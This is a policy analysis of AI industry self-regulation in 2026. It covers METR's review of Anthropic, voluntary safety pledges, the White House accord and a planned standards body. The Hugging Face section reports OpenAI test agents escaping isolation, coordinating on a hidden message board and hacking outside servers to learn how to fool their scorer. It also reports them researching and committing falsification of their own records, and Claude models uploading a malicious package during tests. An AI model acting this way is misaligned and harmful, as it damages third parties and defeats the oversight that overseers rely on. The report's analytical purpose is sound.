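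The terms of these reviews favoured the company. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next project. Between August and October, its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

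They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Adding other developers' models to the calculation reduced this to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

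Readers could not check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could be dangerous. Anthropic would also lose its lead by doing so, and an outsider can't tell which concern was behind a particular redaction. American nuclear operators keep their inspection reports secret too, but the public can still read a government regulator's assessments of the same plants.

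METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public wording with the private version that METR had read, from which METR calculated a figure of 1.97. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, followed the company's later statements to investors. Together they give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the doubling of progress |
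|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the same report | Best estimate just below 2, but plausibly above it |
| Early November | Amended prospectus for investors | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2, with wide uncertainty |
| 9 November | Safety document for the model Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though Anthropic is uncertain |
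| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible because, as Zinner explains, one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected research progress. Anthropic based its announcement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

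The gap between the two August versions is harder to defend. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair reading of the best estimate, but it left out the company's doubt about whether it had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intended as an early warning.

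Only Anthropic could decide that it had met the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it had, but her opinion had no effect under the policy. The decision also did not oblige the company to stop. Anthropic's original policy would have required it to pause if the necessary safeguards were not ready, whereas the current one requires it to carry out its own plan. In Anthropic's favour, it announced the decision five days after METR's assessment, in a filing where a misleading statement could lead to lawsuits from investors. It is impossible to say whether it would have done so without METR.

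### Why poor performers might sign

A pledge without penalties can attract the companies that least deserve credit for signing it. Signing most helps companies with poor records, because it improves their reputation, and they lose little if they break the promise. Careful companies gain less because customers cannot tell them from the other signatories. In the theory of professional self-regulation, by contrast, members catch offenders to protect their shared reputation.

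Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the idea on the American chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the industry's main trade association created a code of safety and environmental practice called Responsible Care. All members had to adopt it, but in its early years it had no outside audits or explicit penalties.

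King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies. Members tended to be the dirtier firms, and they reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. The study can't establish what members would have done without the programme, because companies chose whether to join. Still, it doesn't support the idea that signing a code is enough to improve a company's conduct.

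The evidence on AI companies fits only part of this pattern. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74 per cent on average, and the other ten companies 41 per cent, so the Forum had not attracted the poor performers. But the scoring rewards published documents, and large companies publish more of them. The Seoul commitments fit the pattern better. xAI signed them and published a framework, yet it failed the 2026 index, and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

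King and Lenox's second finding, that members improved more slowly, may be the more relevant warning. The four companies with the highest grades in the index are among those that weakened their promises to pause. Competition gave all the companies that weakened those promises the same reason to do so, whether or not they were bad companies when they signed.

### What the pledges produced

The pledges have also achieved things that might have taken a legislature years. Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies experiment and use the same methods in several countries. In 2023 nobody had an established test for whether an AI model could speed up AI research. By 2026 Anthropic had a numerical threshold for it, and outsiders were arguing over whether the true figure was 1.9 or 1.4.

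Companies have also disclosed some of their own failures. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in its August report that a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months. This is evidence that the reports contain embarrassing facts, and that the company's internal checks can miss a serious fault for most of a year.

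Some companies have let outsiders look for such faults. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. Later in 2026, another three-week exercise tested OpenAI's. Both exercises exposed new vulnerabilities. Either company could have refused, and most developers have not opened their systems in this way.

According to GovAI, the frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The laws influenced the frameworks in turn. The Future of Life Institute observed that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Ogus similarly found that older self-regulatory bodies enforced their rules more strictly when they feared a public agency.

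## Break-ins by AI models in 2026 and the White House accord

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during tests. These break-ins are the closest the AI industry has come to a scandal like Bristol or Shipman, though nobody died and the reported damage was small. Two states have since demanded evidence from OpenAI, and one has sued it. The White House's main response has been another voluntary pledge.

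### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was using a set of practice problems called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could attack vulnerable software. It gave each problem to AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

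OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained some private data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. Nobody had told them to do any of this. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

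About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Others declined, and some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical.

Some of the practice problems may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had reached them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

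The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, having gone to the police without knowing who was responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly a day later.

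OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared service, and security staff repaired it and let the tests resume. OpenAI says the leaders of that repair did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The company also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

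At Bristol, Stephen Bolsin's warning had at least reached senior colleagues, whereas on OpenAI's account the warning never reached the people who needed it.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused one kind of training for its next models, kept its largest planned training run on hold and required monitoring of all similar tests on its more capable models. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to stop the activity. The pause was expensive and delayed OpenAI's research, so the response was more than public relations. OpenAI will decide for itself when the new safeguards are good enough to resume training.

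### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models were also at fault, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

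Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, extensively researched how to falsify records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated.

In August, CNN's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) noted that Meta had also disclosed unsanctioned actions by its systems during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, the first known case of its kind involving Google's AI.

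METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Most of what the public knows about the break-ins comes from the companies whose models carried them out. A company that monitors its models badly will find fewer incidents to disclose, so the number of disclosed incidents is a poor way to compare the companies' safety.

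### Who investigated

The investigations of the Hugging Face incident differ most in whether the investigator could make OpenAI hand over evidence.

| Investigator | What it did in 2026 | Could it compel evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published a 37-page report in August | It held most of the evidence |
| METR and Redwood Research | Published a 91-page report in August | No |
| Members of Congress | Sent questions and requests from August | Their letters could not |
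| Alabama's attorney general | Served a subpoena in August | Yes |
| California's attorney general | Served a subpoena in September and sued in November | Yes |

OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review, Fortune (2026) reported. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The report left out the instructions that researchers had given the agents, and Forlini found it less technical than the account Hugging Face had published a month earlier. Readers can use Hugging Face's account to check part of what happened, but it can't explain decisions made inside OpenAI.

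Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. So they did not look into why OpenAI had failed to act on the signs in May, the question an inquiry into the company would probably have started with.

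OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a description of the terms. The researchers said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, and it deserves some credit for inviting the researchers back twice and giving them more data after they pointed out gaps.

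METR acknowledged that it relies on companies for access and that a harsh report might discourage them from granting it again. It wrote that this had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. A regulator with legal powers has less reason to worry about this because it does not need a company's permission to investigate. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

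Congress began with voluntary requests. In early August, the House of Representatives' cybersecurity committee asked for a briefing, according to Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026). A group of House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and wanted chief executives to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker could arrange that, according to Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026).

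In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI and asked for internal communications by 1 October. He complained that the outside researchers had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On the same day the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. OpenAI told both senators that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

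Fifteen Republican state attorneys general went further and told OpenAI to preserve its documents. On 24 August one of them, Alabama's Steve Marshall, served a subpoena for evidence in his investigation of whether the company broke the state's consumer protection laws.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Lawyers have also brought a class action over the break-in, arguing that the agents' autonomy is no defence for the company that ran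 them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was reportedly stepping up a probe of OpenAI and other developers in the autumn (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Europe's rules might not apply at all to the model most responsible (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

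By early December, two bodies had used their power to compel evidence, but neither had held a public inquiry. The Bristol and Shipman inquiries could call witnesses, publish findings and recommend changes to the whole system of regulation. Bonta's case is narrower because it concerns whether one company broke particular laws. It could still make internal documents public, but OpenAI could settle before that happens.

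### Warnings from inside

The most damaging claim about OpenAI came from The New York Times, which reported at the end of September that the company had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The newspaper had seen emails in which executives pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

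This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, in which one team failed to pass information to another. Both accounts could be true if the staff were worried about security in general and not about the message board in particular. An inquiry that could demand all the emails and question the people who wrote them would have a good chance of finding out.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September. He wrote that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed that safeguards for far more capable AI were lacking. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

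These warnings were about the industry's future. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction the way an inquiry could check Bolsin's figures, so a company can more easily treat the forecast as an honest difference of opinion.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, was closer to the company's day-to-day decisions. He had quit by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

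On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with their safety concerns or their willingness to voice them. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job.

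No one can choose between these accounts without seeing the messages. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what its staff tell outsiders, since a leak could help competitors or expose a security weakness. But outside evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who may say less after seeing three colleagues lose their jobs. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. They could be right even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them.

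Doctors once had a similar problem, when their professional codes treated criticism of a colleague's skill as misconduct. A confidentiality policy has a different purpose, but it can have the same effect if employees can't tell which conversations it forbids.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

At the end of September President Trump met the heads of several AI companies at the White House, and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House's later statement lists as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign this accord, and neither did any Chinese or European developer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an industry standards body.

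Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as having four layers: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the signatories agreed some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The table below uses the dates from Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

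| Promise | Deadline | What a company could leave undone and still meet the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models and keep them out of systems they should not enter | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Showing an outsider that the controls work |
| An internal team to monitor model safety | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Letting the team stop a test |
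| An external auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Finishing an audit |
| A review of compliance by an independent committee of the board | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | Holding the meeting |

In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which is more accurate as long as there is no penalty.

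The first promise responds directly to the break-ins, but the other three might not have prevented the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee and staff who monitored its models. The monitoring failed because OpenAI had not applied it to these tests. An outside auditor might have noticed the omission, but only with permission to examine internal tests of a model that the company did not plan to release. The companies will also choose and pay their auditors, as Enron did, which leaves open who should check the auditors' work.

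### For and against the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models. Doctors and lawyers used the same argument from expertise. It is partly right, since METR's researchers had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to analyse the Hugging Face records. But METR still corrected a common account of why the attack happened, so outsiders evidently can inspect these systems if a company gives them enough access and time.

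The accord's supporters can also point to its speed. The companies signed it about ten weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, whereas British ministers spent eight years on audit reform after Carillion and then dropped the bill. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said technological change had already made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, which is a reason to favour rules that can be updated quickly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start and said the companies would do more.

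*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord is weakest on the race, because it states no penalty for a company that neglects its controls to get ahead. Amazon, Microsoft and foreign developers have not made the accord's promise.

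Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could deal with anyone who used AI for harm. Duball noted that he did not mention the FTC. That omission was significant because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public. The accord has no penalties of its own, but a company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor might still face an FTC case. State consumer protection laws, such as the one Alabama is relying on, could work in a similar way. They would be much less useful against a company that hired an auditor and gave it little to examine.

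### The Dumfries House Principles

Several of the same companies signed a British pledge in early December. The pledge began two months earlier, when King Charles III invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text.

In the ten Dumfries House Principles, developers promise to make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keep it under human control and to protect the environment. Other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, as well as Microsoft, which had stayed out of the White House accord.

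LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Even if they do, they would be hard to enforce, because people can argue indefinitely about whether a model is prudent or respects human dignity. The White House accord is easier to check because it calls for each of its six signatories to hire an external auditor by 1 January 2027.

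## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The White House accord leaves open who should check the auditors that AI companies hire. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body that would accredit those auditors and write common safety standards. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers in the United States. FINRA gets most of its power from federal law, but the companies' current plan does not rely on federal law.

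### How FINRA works

FINRA is part of a system of supervised self-regulation that began with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) presents the system as President Roosevelt's alternative to a government takeover of finance, after two senators had urged him to more or less nationalise the banks. Stock exchanges kept regulating their own members, but a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervised them. Congress extended the arrangement to associations of brokers in 1938. FINRA was formed in 2007, when a brokers' association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its members.

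Brokers did not have to join the association at first, but the 1938 law let members deny nonmembers the discounts they gave each other. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. More than 3,000 firms now belong, according to Thomas, and their fees give FINRA a budget of about $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

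FINRA writes rules for brokers, such as how they treat customers, supervise staff and keep records. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A complete rewrite of a rule takes effect only after public comment and SEC approval, which often take a few months.

FINRA also examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine brokers, order them to repay customers, suspend them, or permanently bar them from the business. A broker who loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

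### Two scandals

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of prices on the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for most of the heavily traded shares in the study they almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at the same quotes lost at least $250 to the dealer, when the loss could have been $125 with a gap of one eighth.

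FINRA's predecessor ran Nasdaq and was responsible for policing its dealers. The SEC censured it in 1996 and required changes to its board, including seats for the public. Investors also sued the dealers for fixing prices, and the dealers settled for about $1 billion.

Bernard Madoff, who confessed in December 2008 to a fraud worth about $65 billion on paper, had once sat on the same association's board. Its examiners had inspected his brokerage for years without finding the fraud, which he ran through a separate advisory business. FINRA responded by creating an office for whistleblowers. The SEC had also missed the fraud, despite receiving six substantial complaints about him, so the case doesn't show that a government agency would have done better.

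Thomas treats this history as an advantage, because a new body can copy the fixes. The SEC has also repeatedly reviewed the model and concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. But the SEC was judging a system it helps run and would have to pay to replace.

### From Hassabis's essay to the Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of FINRA on 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face announced the break-in at its servers. He wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain was probably only a few years away.

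Under Demis Hassabis's plan, frontier developers would submit models for review up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, models would be "required to pass" them before deployment in the United States (SiliconANGLE). The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Developers would fund the body. Fortune (2026) reported that its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source AI community, whose members publish models for anyone to use and modify.

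The idea was popular with Hassabis's competitors. *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among its supporters. A month earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested that the government supervise AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration supervises aviation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and they wanted a body that could restrict access to the most dangerous ones.

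Within days the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The SEC would have overseen the new body. Fortune called the SEC the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them, though another agency has a similar arrangement for futures traders. No agency has that authority over AI developers, so an executive order could have set up a voluntary scheme much more easily than a compulsory one.

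*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials drafted an order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A fuller account by Li Jia (李佳) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards before the government went any further.

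The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* revealed in September 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing an AI standards body. OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body would have no government oversight and might open by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had not announced a launch by early December, and the most detailed accounts of the plan date from September.

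According to Li, the Standards Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. It would also accredit auditors. But the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, so they may choose their first auditors before anyone can accredit them.

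The working group had discussed several well-known people for the senior jobs, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, which has reviewed both Anthropic and OpenAI. The organisers had not yet approached all the candidates.

### What the plan lacks

The table compares FINRA's main features with what the September reports disclosed about the Standards Authority.

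| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers | Undecided, and no law would require it |
| Funding | Fees from members | Not disclosed |
| Board | Majority from outside the industry | Not disclosed |
| Approval of rules | The SEC | No government approval |
| Examinations | FINRA's staff inspect members | Support for outside testers, with a decision still to come on whether it runs tests itself |
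| Penalties | Fines, repayment, suspension and permanent bars | Not set out |
| Appeals | Within FINRA, then the SEC and the courts | Not disclosed |

The companies may close some of these gaps before the launch. They could give outsiders a majority on the board and publish an appeals procedure without anyone's permission, but they cannot make membership compulsory or give the penalties legal force. If a developer's model failed a safety test, the other members could criticise the developer or perhaps expel it, but the developer could still release the model. By contrast, a broker that FINRA bars has to stop trading. Like the planned body, INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body, has no legal powers of its own, but its members answer to a government regulator that can close their plants.

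The Standards Authority might not cover the whole industry. Li reports that the organisers did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, though these companies might be added later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to entry that open-model developers had little say in designing. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety body, doubted that another organisation would solve much, and thought companies and policymakers sometimes created new ones simply to answer public worry.

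Hassabis's review would begin shortly before a model's release, so it would also miss models that companies never plan to release. Most of the attack on Hugging Face came from one of these, an OpenAI research model. FINRA inspects how a broker runs its business and doesn't wait for the broker to launch a new product. An AI body could do the same if its members gave it access to their internal tests, which is a larger concession than handing over a model 30 days before release.

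### The case for compulsory membership

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, argued in April for a body much closer to FINRA. Under this proposal, Congress would create a new agency with a role like the SEC's and require every large frontier developer to join a self-regulator. The Frontier Model Forum could become that self-regulator. Each member would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Staff on loan from the companies would help write the technical rules.

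Suppose a model scored above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Under Thomas's plan, its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were poor, the developer would have to make the model safer or keep it off the market. A developer that released it anyway would face a fine or a suspension order, and the agency could sue if the self-regulator did nothing.

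A company that delays a model for safety can lose customers to one that doesn't, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. The careful company would lose much less if membership were compulsory and the same rule delayed everyone. This is the best argument for a supervised body over a voluntary one, though American rules would not bind a Chinese developer outside the American market.

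Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's 3,000. Outsiders could watch a dozen companies closely, and a fraudster like Madoff would find it harder to avoid detection. But each company would have far more influence over the body. FINRA can expel a small broker without losing much of its income, whereas an AI body that suspended Google might be punishing one of its main funders. Thomas proposes independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene.

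Thomas is less worried that large companies would use the rules to keep out new ones, since training a frontier model already costs billions and compliance would add little to that. This is a reasonable answer about cost, but it doesn't address rules that forbid a competitor's way of doing business, such as a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models. That ban might be justified on safety grounds, but it would also help companies that sell access to closed models.

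Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, wants Congress to adopt the same general model with strong legal protections against cartels. He predicts that no consumer or business would use an AI product from outside the system, just as no investor would use a broker outside FINRA. But investors avoid unregistered brokers largely because those brokers may not legally trade for them, and no similar law would stop customers from using an AI model that the Standards Authority had never reviewed.

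Other defenders of industry-led rules put more weight on companies' speed and knowledge. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argued that nobody in government could or should work out how to regulate AI. It drew on a paper by the law professor Aram Gavoor, who wrote that effective self-regulation reduces the threat of outside regulation and that statutes age faster than the technology they govern. Yet the article ends by imagining a digital regulator that industry would design and Congress would then give legal powers. That regulator would have more government backing than the Standards Authority.

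Thomas also called a supervised self-regulator the most politically viable option, because it gives people worried about safety binding rules and gives the industry a part in writing them. The events of summer 2026 count against that prediction, because the White House did not adopt a similar proposal even though three of the largest developers and a senior cabinet member supported it.

### Money, secrets and measurement

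A board with a public majority would not settle every question of independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, raised five design questions about independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. It appeared in July, when the White House was still considering a supervised body.

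The paper compares an AI regulator that depends on developers' money to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold bonds paid the agencies to rate those bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. FINRA has more public governors than industry ones, but according to the paper there is a continuing concern that the public governors' interests can change and draw the board away from public priorities. The paper proposes that money from outside the industry pay for deciding what counts as safe, and that developers' money pay for shared testing equipment. A body without government backing would have to rely on charities or other donors for the outside money.

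The standards body would face a national security problem that FINRA has never had. A body with early access to every frontier model would know which ones could help an attacker break into a power grid, and foreign spies would want that knowledge. If intelligence agencies took control of the body to protect its secrets, the public would learn little from its work. If the body avoided sensitive tests, a hostile government might discover a dangerous ability before the United States did.

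Allied governments may not accept an American body, funded by American companies, as a legitimate judge of international standards. Two days before The Information described the Standards Authority, 21 countries and the European Union had called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. Americans who worry about jobs and privacy may not trust a body that tests only for weapons and hacking.

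The questions about access and measurement are more immediate. Companies now decide what to show outside evaluators, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Most people who can test a frontier model well already work in the private sector. They have no settled method, since tests quickly become outdated as models improve and a certificate can stop being valid when a developer modifies the model. An industry body is well placed to recruit these experts and improve the tests, but without legal powers it would depend on its members' goodwill for access.

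### Critics of self-policing, and Meta

In September, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, called for some means of ensuring that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. A month later, he complained in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the White House accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. The Standards Authority would be open to the same objection, though three companies would define the scope together.

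Wheeler thinks companies can take part in setting standards. In a 2024 article for Brookings, a Washington think tank, he and Blair Levin called for enforceable safety standards that apply to every developer, because without them some would neglect safety and the rest of society would bear the consequences. This is close to Thomas's argument about competition. Wheeler and Thomas both want standards backed by law, but the Standards Authority would have no legal force.

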